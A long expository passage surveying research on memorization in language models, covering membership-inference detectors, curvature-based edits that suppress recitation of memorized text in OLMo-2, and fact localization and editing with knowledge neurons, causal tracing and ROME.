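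Circuits might provide a more specific signal than a probe, because researchers can test whether a circuit causes recitation. *Guess or Recall?* only finds attention patterns that accompany it. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a circuit for starting a recitation that has 141 connections, or 0.43% of the model's total. A circuit for continuing one has only 14. It was easier to stop recitation by disrupting the circuits than to produce it by activating them.

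One possible explanation is that a small trigger controls when the model uses memorized text, while the text itself is spread more widely through the network. A monitor could then track the trigger. But the same study raises the possibility that such small circuits are only a critical part of the mechanism, so an inactive trigger wouldn't prove that the model is composing new text.

### Having been in the training data

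Most recent work with internal signals concerns membership, which is whether a text was in the training data, rather than memorization, which is whether the trained model can reproduce it. A model can be trained on a blog post once and be unable to reproduce any of it. It can also reproduce a famous speech that appears in a new book, even though the book was not in its training data. A perfect membership detector would correctly classify the blog post as training data and the book as unseen, but neither result would show what the model can reproduce.

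In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) built a detector called memTrace, which uses measurements of a model's activity to predict whether a text was in its training data. The measurements include how confident each layer is about the next token, how concentrated the model's attention is, and how much the activations change from one layer to the next. For Pythia 1B, there were 2,085 measurements per text. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, made the prediction from these measurements.

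memTrace achieved an average AUC of 0.85. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On Wikipedia passages, memTrace reached 0.89 for Pythia 1B, while measuring only how well the model predicts the text gave 0.50. Features from the middle layers worked best.

This test is fairer than WikiMIA because the seen and unseen passages came from the training and test portions of the same collection. But all nine methods that Makhija and colleagues compare with memTrace query the model, so the comparison doesn't show how well a classifier could do from the text alone. Results also depend on which unseen texts are chosen. On computer code, the AUC for Pythia 1B rose from 0.73 to 0.84 when the unseen texts shared fewer long phrases with the training data.

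They also ran the same detector on versions of the passages in which another model had replaced roughly 15% of the words while keeping the meaning. For Pythia 1B on Wikipedia, it recognised only 14.6% of the reworded training passages. The detector therefore seems to respond much more to exact wording than to content. However, the replacements may have made the passages slightly unnatural, and this alone could have made them look unfamiliar.

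*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher scores using attention alone. With Llama 2 13B, its detector reached an AUC of 0.996 on short WikiMIA passages. Counting words works so well on WikiMIA that this score is only weak evidence of what the model remembers.

### Stored information or better access to it?

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, used more of the necessary controls. They trained a simple probe on each layer's activations to detect whether a text was in the training data, and compared it with a text-only classifier and with probes trained on shuffled labels. On a harder version of WikiMIA, the probe's AUC for Alibaba's Qwen2 7B peaked at 0.78 around layer 20, well above the text-only classifier. The other two benchmarks used conversations from the later training of Tulu 3, an open model. Scores on these peaked at the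 second-to-last layer, at 0.553 and 0.605, not much better than guessing.

The 0.78 is still hard to interpret, because the seen and unseen pages come from different periods. A language model's activations capture references to people and events that a word count would miss, so they may reveal a page's date better than the text-only classifier can.

The researchers also asked what training changes. It could put more information about a text into the activations, or it could help the model use information that is already there. They measured both at every layer $\ell$ by how well the correct next token can be predicted:

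$$G(\ell) = D(\ell) - U(\ell)$$

$D$ is how much a newly trained probe improves on a baseline that uses only token frequencies. $U$ is the improvement when the model's own output step is applied to the same activation, as in the logit lens. The gap between them, $G$, is information that is present but not yet used by the model. To isolate the effect of membership, the study compared the change in each score for mathematics problems in the training set with the change for problems left out of it.

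The answer depended on the type of training. When Tulu 2 7B learned to predict the written solutions token by token, both $D$ and $U$ rose more for the training problems than for the problems left out. The researchers then tried methods that reward a model for reconstructing a solution, to reveal what it had seen. These left $D$ almost unchanged but created a difference in $U$ of up to 0.20 nats between the two groups, which makes the correct token about 22% more likely for the training problems. The difference arose because the methods made the model worse at using its information overall, but less so for solutions it had trained on.

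Activation patching showed that this difference arose between layers 8 and 20 on one of the two sets of problems, but the result for the other was less clear. Each run used only 32 or 64 problems. $D$ measures information in the activations, so a high value doesn't show that the weights contain a whole solution.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Qwen2 7B only for correct final answers. After training, its accuracy was 8.2 percentage points higher on the training problems than on the others, up from a gap of 0.9. But its predictions of the written solutions could not be used to tell which problems it had trained on (AUC 0.494). This is unsurprising, since the training data contained the problems and answers but no written solutions. Still, the test is a clear case of training affecting what a model can do without making it memorize a text.

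### Steering between two modes

If recall had its own direction in the activations, researchers could also push a model away from it. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations for questions that need reasoning, such as (5+2)×3, and for questions that need memory, such as the capital of the USA. They subtracted one average from the other:

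$$r = \text{average } h \text{ on reasoning questions} - \text{average } h \text{ on memory questions}$$

Adding a multiple of $r$ to the activations improved four models' answers to reasoning questions, and subtracting it improved their answers to memory questions. The direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects and in both English and Chinese, so it doesn't just mark one topic or language. Programming problems, which plausibly need both reasoning and memory, fell near the boundary. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that such a direction exists but points out that studying a model at one moment can't show whether the direction changes with further training.

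In *Generalization or Memorization*, Zhang (2025) combined steering with a probe, steering more strongly when the probe indicated more memorization. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62.1% to 68.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the score rose from 55.4% to 61.8%. In one example, the unsteered model repeated the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the steered model corrected it.

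The probe's training data is a serious weakness, because the examples of generalization were all GSM8K problems and the examples of memorization were all TruthfulQA questions. The probe could have learned to distinguish arithmetic from trivia, and the steering could have encouraged a step-by-step style that helps with both kinds of question. The scores did improve, but that isn't good evidence that the model has a memorizing mode.

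Both studies also use "memorization" to mean something other than verbatim recall. A model can answer that Washington is the US capital, or repeat a myth about knuckles, without having stored a particular sentence. Steering it away from such answers might not affect its ability to reproduce the text of *Harry Potter*.

### What a detector can establish about one passage

A good average score can still leave a lot of doubt about a particular passage. At its strictest reported setting, the attention detector from *AttenMIA* finds 87.9% of training passages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Suppose an investigator checks 100,000 passages, 1,000 of them from the training data, and these error rates hold. The detector would correctly flag 879 passages and wrongly flag 990, so more than half of the flagged passages would be false alarms.

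Judgements about whether a particular text was in the training data can also depend on chance. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) found that even strong methods stay below an AUC of 0.7 in practical settings. Because training involves randomness, many of their decisions about single texts were statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. The paper also found that success at detecting membership has no simple relationship to other measures of privacy.

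The probability test from the book studies is usually a better way to detect verbatim memorization than a probe. It gives more direct evidence, and anyone who can read a model's activations can also run it. But probability alone can't always distinguish recalling a passage from guessing it. The classifiers in *Guess or Recall?* could help with this. They were right about 90% of the time on test sets with equal numbers of each category, but that accuracy may not hold for novels, which make up little of the text Pythia reproduces from memory.

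Huang and colleagues suggest that a model recalls only some tokens of a passage and works out the rest. If so, a single label for the whole passage may also be too coarse, and researchers would need to test each token separately to find the ones that came from memory.

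## Can the weights be sorted into shared and single-use directions?

In Du and colleagues' addition model, a single neuron took part in both ordinary sums and a memorized wrong answer, so switching it off would have damaged both. But two abilities could share the same weights and still be separable. Suppose a model has only two weights, and uses their sum to write grammatical sentences and their difference to recite a passage. Deleting either weight would harm both abilities, but an experimenter could remove only the recitation by setting the weights equal while keeping their sum the same.

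A direction in weight space is a combination of weight changes, such as raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount. A model with billions of weights has billions of independent directions, so finding the ones that hold memorized text requires a way to rank them. One candidate is loss curvature, or how sharply the model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction.

### From one passage to the average

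Training moves the weights until small changes no longer reduce the error much. From there, moving the weights a distance $t$ along a direction $d$ raises the error by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, t^2\, c_d, \qquad c_d = d^{\top} H d$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of the error's second derivatives and $c_d$ is the curvature along $d$. The same small step does ten times as much damage in a direction with a curvature of 20 as in one with a curvature of 2.

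A network's error tends to curve sharply around examples it has memorized. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed using this curvature to measure how far an image classifier has memorized a training image. They varied the image rather than the weights, but the reasoning is similar for both. A small disturbance can ruin an answer that is right only because the network recognises that exact example, but an answer that follows from a general pattern usually survives.

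*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) argues that memorized text is in the flatter directions rather than the sharpest ones when sharpness is averaged over many texts. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Suppose, for example, that a model has six directions and we measure its error on 100 texts. Every text relies on directions 1, 2 and 3, which might hold grammar and common vocabulary. Three texts are memorized passages, and each also relies on one of the other three directions, which no other text uses.

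| Direction | Curvature for passage A | For passage B | For passage C | For each of the other 97 texts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |

For passage A alone, direction 4 is ten times as sharp as any shared direction. Averaged over all 100 texts, it is only a tenth as sharp, because the other 99 contribute nothing. If the weights extend a distance of 1 along every direction, removing their components along directions 4, 5 and 6 raises the error on each of the three memorized passages by 10 and leaves the other 97 texts unaffected. That increase would probably stop the model from reciting the passages. Removing the component along direction 1 would instead add 1 to the error on every text.

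The average curvature of a direction is therefore how often texts use it multiplied by how strongly they depend on it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) arrives at the same product in a theory of what a model with limited capacity will learn. In that theory, the model learns a rare feature only if the feature's frequency times its strength is greater than the same product for the weakest common feature.

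However, a ranking by average curvature could miss the passages that a model has seen most often. If passage A appeared in 11 of the 100 texts, direction 4 would have an average of 2.2 and rank above grammar.

### Estimating curvature in a large model

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. One matrix in an MLP layer might take in 4,000 numbers and put out 11,000, which makes 44 million weights and about two quadrillion pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore needed an estimate that took less computation.

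They used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its weights. It is an average of products of gradients:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\big]$$

If the tokens $y$ are drawn from the model's own predictions, $F$ equals the average curvature of the error. This still leaves two quadrillion entries, so the researchers applied K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a shortcut that other researchers had developed to speed up training. For a single weight matrix $W$ it gives

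$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \quad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}]$$

Here $a$ is the activation going into the matrix, and $g$ is the gradient at its output, which measures how much the error would change if the output changed. So $A$ records which input patterns are common, and $G$ records which changes in the output matter. $\otimes$ means that every entry of $A$ is multiplied by every entry of $G$. Together, the two tables have only about 137 million entries.

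*AI Engram* (2026) explains that K-FAC treats the layers as independent of each other, and the activations in each layer as independent of the gradients. It could therefore misjudge a direction whose rare input patterns are the ones where the output matters most, as we might expect with a memorized passage. *LSVD* (2026) points out that K-FAC can also overestimate the curvature in one layer and underestimate it in another. That is less of a problem for Merullo and colleagues, because they rank directions only within one matrix at a time.

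Their edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text and calculate $A$ and $G$ for the MLP matrices.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both tables. Each eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$ is an independent input pattern, and its eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is the average strength of that pattern. The eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$ do the same for changes in the output.
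3. Rewrite the weights as a sum of components, $W = \sum_{ij} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$, where $C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$. Each component is a small rule: if the input contains pattern $v_j$, push the output towards $u_i$.
4. Rank the components by the product $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Keep them from the top down until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The 60% is a share of the curvature, not of the weights. If $A$ had eigenvalues 10 and 1, and $G$ had 4 and 1, their products would be 40, 10, 4 and 1. The largest alone is 73% of the total, so the edit would delete the other three components.

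Merullo and colleagues edited only layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B's 32 layers, and only two of the three matrices in each MLP layer. The ranking requires no list of memorized passages, but they chose these layers and the 60% threshold by trying many settings on passages they knew the model had memorized.

### What the edit removes

The researchers collected 1,000 memorized passages from the training data, each with a 64-token prompt and a 48-token continuation. They used half to choose the settings and half for testing. They also tested the model on 512 historical quotations, asking for the last eight tokens of each. They didn't use the quotations to choose any settings.

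They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that takes a list of passages to suppress and learns which weights to switch off. They also tried deleting the smallest components from a plain singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components by size without using any text.

| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity on other text |
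|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Plain SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The rise from 19.04 to 22.84 means the average probability the model gives to the correct token fell by about a sixth, which isn't trivial.

The result on quotations is more impressive. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed passages like those on its list, whereas the curvature edit also disrupted text that wasn't used to design it. This suggests that many memorized passages depend on the same region of the ranking.

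But SVD, in the last row of the table, did about as well without measuring curvature, which poses a problem for a theory based on curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components of a matrix may happen to line up with its sharpest directions, but they didn't test this directly. Possibly, deleting almost any set of minor components from these layers would stop exact recitation, as even rounding errors can sometimes do.

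The paper has better evidence for curvature elsewhere. Before editing anything, the researchers measured how strongly different texts activated different parts of the ranking. At the input to layer 22, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized passages did. The bands in between fell in the expected order for curvature but not for SVD. The curvature edit also removed more of the quotations from a smaller model, OLMo-2 1B, where it left 27.7% of them intact and SVD left 39.6%.

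An image classifier provided a cleaner test. The researchers trained it with random labels on 10% of its images, so that it had to memorize those labels. After the edit, the share of these images for which it gave the memorized label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share for which it gave the correct label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, although it had never been trained on the correct labels for these images. With SVD, that share was 58.9%. The edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, so in this case memorization had been lowering accuracy.

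Exact matching overstates how completely the edits removed memorized text from the language models. Given the start of the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, up to "number four", the edited 7B model continued with "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they". An exact-match test would count this as a success because of the added "London", even though the rest of the continuation matches the book word for word. The edited 1B model no longer reproduced the sentence and instead placed the family in a village called Barnsley.

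On average, turning the edited model's output into the original training passage would take changes equal to 70% of the passage's length, so most outputs differed substantially from the source. But the model could still reproduce some of the text. When the researchers shifted the starting point of the prompts, the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have erased the passages, and expect that further training could bring some of them back.

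The edited 7B model also still reproduced the opening of the US Constitution and a verse from the parable of the pearl, as the made-up example predicts for text that appears in many places. But it no longer reproduced the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, which is also well known, so a few sample outputs aren't enough to show whether repetition protects a passage.

### From recitation to reasoning

Merullo and colleagues then gave the edited model a range of standard tests and calculated how much of its original score it kept:

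| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorized passages and quotations | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the edited model kept 83% of its score when it had to answer from memory and 95% when the researchers supplied the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit therefore seems to harm recall of facts much more than the ability to read a question and find the answer on the page.

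The range for logical reasoning covers only some of the tests, and results on some of the others were worse. For example, accuracy on a test of following directions fell from 70.8% to 62.4%. But accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on a test of evaluating expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not".

The edited model got worse at mathematics mainly because it made arithmetic errors. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized many small sums, which the edit then removed along with other memorized text. Or it may calculate using precise mechanisms that few other texts need. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. If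 the second is, flat directions contain some sophisticated general skills.

The model's accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but changed by only a few points on countries' largest cities. The researchers ranked the types of fact using results from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the order is approximate. Still, we would expect this pattern if average curvature is frequency times strength.

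These results make it hard to read the ranking as a division between wording and meaning. The edit harmed recall of facts, such as a chief executive's name, and arithmetic far more than it harmed logic. Nobody owns such facts or arithmetic, and a model can state the facts in any number of ways. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, accurately describes low curvature as corresponding to "memorized content and other rarely-used patterns". The second half of that phrase matters as much for copyright as the first, because the method distinguishes what a model rarely uses from what it uses widely. An idea found in one obscure article could rank near the bottom, and a much-quoted line from a song near the top.

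### Exact curvature in small networks

Language models are too big for anyone to check K-FAC's estimates in full, and it's hard to be sure which passages they had to memorize. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) instead studied networks small enough that they could calculate each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, and added 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing.

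The separation worked in the first layer. When Bernstein and colleagues kept only the sharpest directions, about 45 of them, the network classified photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. The separation failed completely in the last layer, where accuracy on photographs and on noise rose together as they kept more directions. They think the network represents both kinds of image in the same way by that point. Merullo and colleagues got their best results on images by editing the first and last MLP layers together, so the best layers to edit seem to depend on the network.

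Bernstein and colleagues also trained a network on photographs, 10% of which had wrong labels. This time the result depended on which images they used to calculate the curvature. In a layer near the end, using only correctly labelled photographs separated the memorized labels from the rest fairly well. Using a sample of all the training images made the separation much weaker, and it failed when they ranked the directions of all the layers together. But choosing clean data requires knowing in advance what the network has memorized. With a language model, researchers could perhaps use text written after the training date, but nobody has shown that this would help.

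Are the flat directions really private? Bernstein and colleagues measured this with a participation ratio. If $c_i$ is how much image $i$ contributes to the curvature of a direction, the ratio over $n$ images is

$$\Psi = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i c_i^2}$$

This ratio equals 1 if every image contributes equally, and $1/n$ if only one image contributes. In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the sharpest directions to the flattest. Photographs dominated the sharpest directions, and noise images contributed mostly to the flattest. The flat directions were therefore less widely shared, but most were probably not specific to a single image, because the first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has only 432 weights, too few to give each of 500 noise images its own direction. In the network with wrong labels, mislabelled photographs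 contributed in the same proportion from the sharpest directions to the flattest.

The researchers use a simple mathematical model to explain why useful knowledge can get mixed up with memorized examples. Each training example has $r$ informative features and a "barcode" of $d$ random numbers, which identifies the example and lets the model learn its wrong label. Deleting the barcode features after training improves predictions on new data. But the deletion works cleanly only if the informative features stand out, and with $n$ examples a feature does so only if its variance is greater than

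$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n - r}}$$

where 1 is the variance of each barcode number. With 100 barcode numbers and $n - r = 400$, the threshold is 1.5. Any informative feature weaker than that blends into the barcodes, and an edit that removes one damages the other. This could be part of the reason why rare facts suffered so much in OLMo-2.

Their last experiment used a tiny three-layer transformer. Each training sequence contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden rule from a limited set, and the model had to predict the final output. Early in training, the model learned to work out new rules from the examples in the sequence. Later it memorized the training rules and lost some of that ability. When the researchers kept only the sharpest directions in the second layer's MLP, the model got worse at the memorized rules and better at new ones, recovering about half of the ability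 it had lost. The same edit to any other component made it worse at both.

The training data never stated these rules, so the model could only infer them from sequences of numbers. What it memorized was therefore closer to a concept than to a text. If flat directions can hold memorized rules as well as memorized sentences, removing them does not selectively remove wording. However, the model was very small, and Bernstein and colleagues warn that the separation may look quite different in larger models.

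### Curvature in image generators

Work on image generators in 2026 has mostly measured how curvature changes with the image, not with the weights. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) looked for parts of a picture that Stable Diffusion had copied from its training data. A copied region hardly varies from one attempt to the next, so changing its pixels makes the picture much less probable, and the curvature there is high. But the same is true of a plain black background that the user asked for. Kim and Lee therefore subtracted the curvature measured without a prompt. The overlap between the identified and copied regions rose from 0.586 to 0.899, where 1 is perfect.

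Kim and Lee distinguish this verbatim memorization from concept memorization, such as knowing a celebrity's face or an artist's style, and say that their method doesn't capture the latter well. Two other studies broadly support the finding that memorized images are sharp. *TACO* (2026) reports that the curvature of memorized images rises steeply near the end of generation. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), memorized images generally had higher curvature than new ones, but the difference wasn't clear for every size of training set. All these results concern individual images, so they support the claim that a memorized example is sharp by itself but don't test what happens in the average over weights.

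Curvature may still be a poor guide to whether a model has memorized a particular work. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* that the average curvature over the training images rose as a model began to copy them. But the curvature of a single image didn't predict how often the model would reproduce it.

### Whose text does a direction serve?

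Merullo and colleagues' ranking has a similar limit. It is based on an average over 20 million tokens, so it doesn't show how much each text contributed. A low rank shows that few texts depend on a direction, but not whether those texts are by Rowling, by Shakespeare or from a newsletter sign-up form. The edit altered the wording of both Rowling, whose work is in copyright, and Shakespeare, whose work is not.

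To connect a direction with a particular book, researchers would have to run the model on that book and calculate its contribution separately. Bernstein and colleagues did something similar with single images, calculating a Fisher matrix for one image and removing its sharpest directions from the network. Removing nine directions for a noise image barely affected accuracy on the photographs, but cut accuracy on the noise images as a group from 100% to 75.6%. The directions that mattered for one memorized image evidently mattered for many others. The directions for mislabelled photographs overlapped much less, and the same procedure left 99.8% of the memorized wrong labels in place.

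Nobody has done this for passages in a large language model. If the directions for different passages overlap as much as those for the noise images did, removing the ones that *Harry Potter* depends on would also damage the model's memory of other books, and no single author could claim those directions. Bernstein and colleagues state that keeping only the sharpest directions doesn't let anyone choose which examples a network forgets.

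## Where are facts stored, and what does editing them change?

Removing the flattest directions from OLMo-2 made it lose rare facts as well as memorized passages. A fact falls between a concept and a passage. It is specific, like a passage, since a model can't infer from general knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. But it doesn't depend on any particular wording, and copyright doesn't protect it.

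Facts are a good test of whether researchers can separate wording from what it conveys, because it is much easier to list the right answers after editing a fact than after editing a scene in a novel. Suppose researchers edit a model so that it puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If they have changed only a stored string, the model will give the new answer to one sentence and the old answer to a paraphrase. An edit that changes the fact itself should also carry over to paraphrases, reversed questions, other languages and anything that follows from the fact, such as which country the tower is in.

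### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual neurons that express a fact. They used BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron in the MLP layers by raising its activation from zero to its usual value $\bar{w}$ and adding up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

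$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

In principle, a neuron's score equals how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if the neuron were set to zero. A neuron that handles grammar could also score highly, so the researchers repeated the search with several wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that most of the wordings shared. This left about four neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five.

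Switching these neurons off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Switching off the most active neurons instead had almost no effect. The researchers also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer from the values attached to the neurons and adding a new one. The new answer became the model's top choice 34% of the time, but never when they edited random neurons. The neurons contribute to the answer, but switching them off left most of its probability intact.

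The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and weakly to one calling it an iconic destination, so they respond to more than the names "Dublin" and "Ireland". But only the first sentence contains the word "capital", so the comparison doesn't show whether they respond to the fact or to a familiar combination of words.

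### Causal tracing

A year later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. They run it normally and save the activations.
2. They add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
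3. They add the same noise but restore one of the saved activations.

The effect of the restored activation is

$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

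Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention later moves the answer to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. The matrix $W$ turns the activations of the layer's neurons into its output. ROME treats the whole list of activations as a single key $k$, and the output $Wk$ as the value stored under it. Moving the Eiffel Tower takes three steps:

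1. Run the model on short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the neurons' activations at the last token. This gives the tower's key, $k_*$.
2. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The search also tries to keep the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" unchanged, so that it still treats the subject as a tower.
3. Change the weights so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

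$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

If we multiply $W'$ by $k_*$, the denominator cancels and the result is exactly $v_*$. The table $C$ records which activations often occur together in Wikipedia text, and $C^{-1}$ directs the change away from patterns that many other subjects use. The update is called "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), this form can help an investigator identify the edited layer.

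A small example leaves out $C$ and uses keys with two numbers and outputs with two scores, one for Paris and one for Rome. The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and its output is (3, 0), so the model outputs Paris. To change that output to (0, 3), the update adds (−3, 3) multiplied by the first number of the key. A landmark with the key (0, 1) keeps its old output, but the output for one with the key (0.6, 0.8) changes by (−1.8, 1.8), which is 60% of the Eiffel Tower's change. The edit therefore affects anything with a similar key, whether that is another phrase for the Eiffel Tower or a different tower in Paris.

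Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements they wrote for this purpose. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. An edit counts as successful if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, even if it would output something else.

| Method | Success on the edited prompt | Success on reworded prompts | Similar subjects still answered correctly |
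|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, so the edit evidently affected more than one sentence. The model described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy both before and after the edit. MEMIT, a successor by the same group, spreads its changes over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

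### Does tracing find the best place to edit?

If tracing shows which layer stores a fact, editing that layer should work best. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, already got right. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at various layers, edited the fact at those layers with ROME, and compared the tracing effects with how well the edits worked.

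The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for the particular fact raised this only to 94.8%. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, a stronger tracing effect was associated with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13). ROME and MEMIT edits still worked for many facts whose tracing effects were strongest outside the layers these methods edit.

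The result is slightly less striking than it sounds, because ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible change in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they got similar results when they scored edits on reworded prompts and similar subjects. They also used other editing methods and tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location should help, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

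Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some of them happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They argue that tracing is still useful for showing where information about a fact is present as the model processes a sentence, though this doesn't establish where a change to the weights would alter the answer. They also credit tracing with identifying the last token of the subject as the right place to edit.

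Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether editing can show where a model encodes truthfulness. Earlier researchers had found 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to encode whether an answer was true. With the original editing method, changing these heads made a model much more truthful than changing random ones did. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edits, 16 random heads did about as well as the original 16, and both did nearly as well as retraining the attention weights throughout the model. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads worked just as well alone. The result may not carry over to single facts, because truthfulness is a broad tendency that a model might adjust from many places. But it does show that an edit needs to be compared with equally optimized edits elsewhere before it counts as evidence of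 location.

Tracing can also locate the same fact in different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are only a few examples, but rephrasing a prompt shouldn't change where a fact is stored. Either the model stores the fact in several layers, or the trace partly reflects how each prompt leads the model to it.

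Some recent results support tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Three ways of locating facts agreed with one another in both models. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest traces were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers with weak traces.

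*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a benefit from using tracing to choose which layers to edit in Gemma 3. On one demanding test of generalization, editing the layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0, compared with 70.9 for editing the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.3 but did slightly worse on a simpler test. The last three layers are a weak comparison, since Hase and colleagues had already found that the final layer of GPT-J was a poor place to edit.

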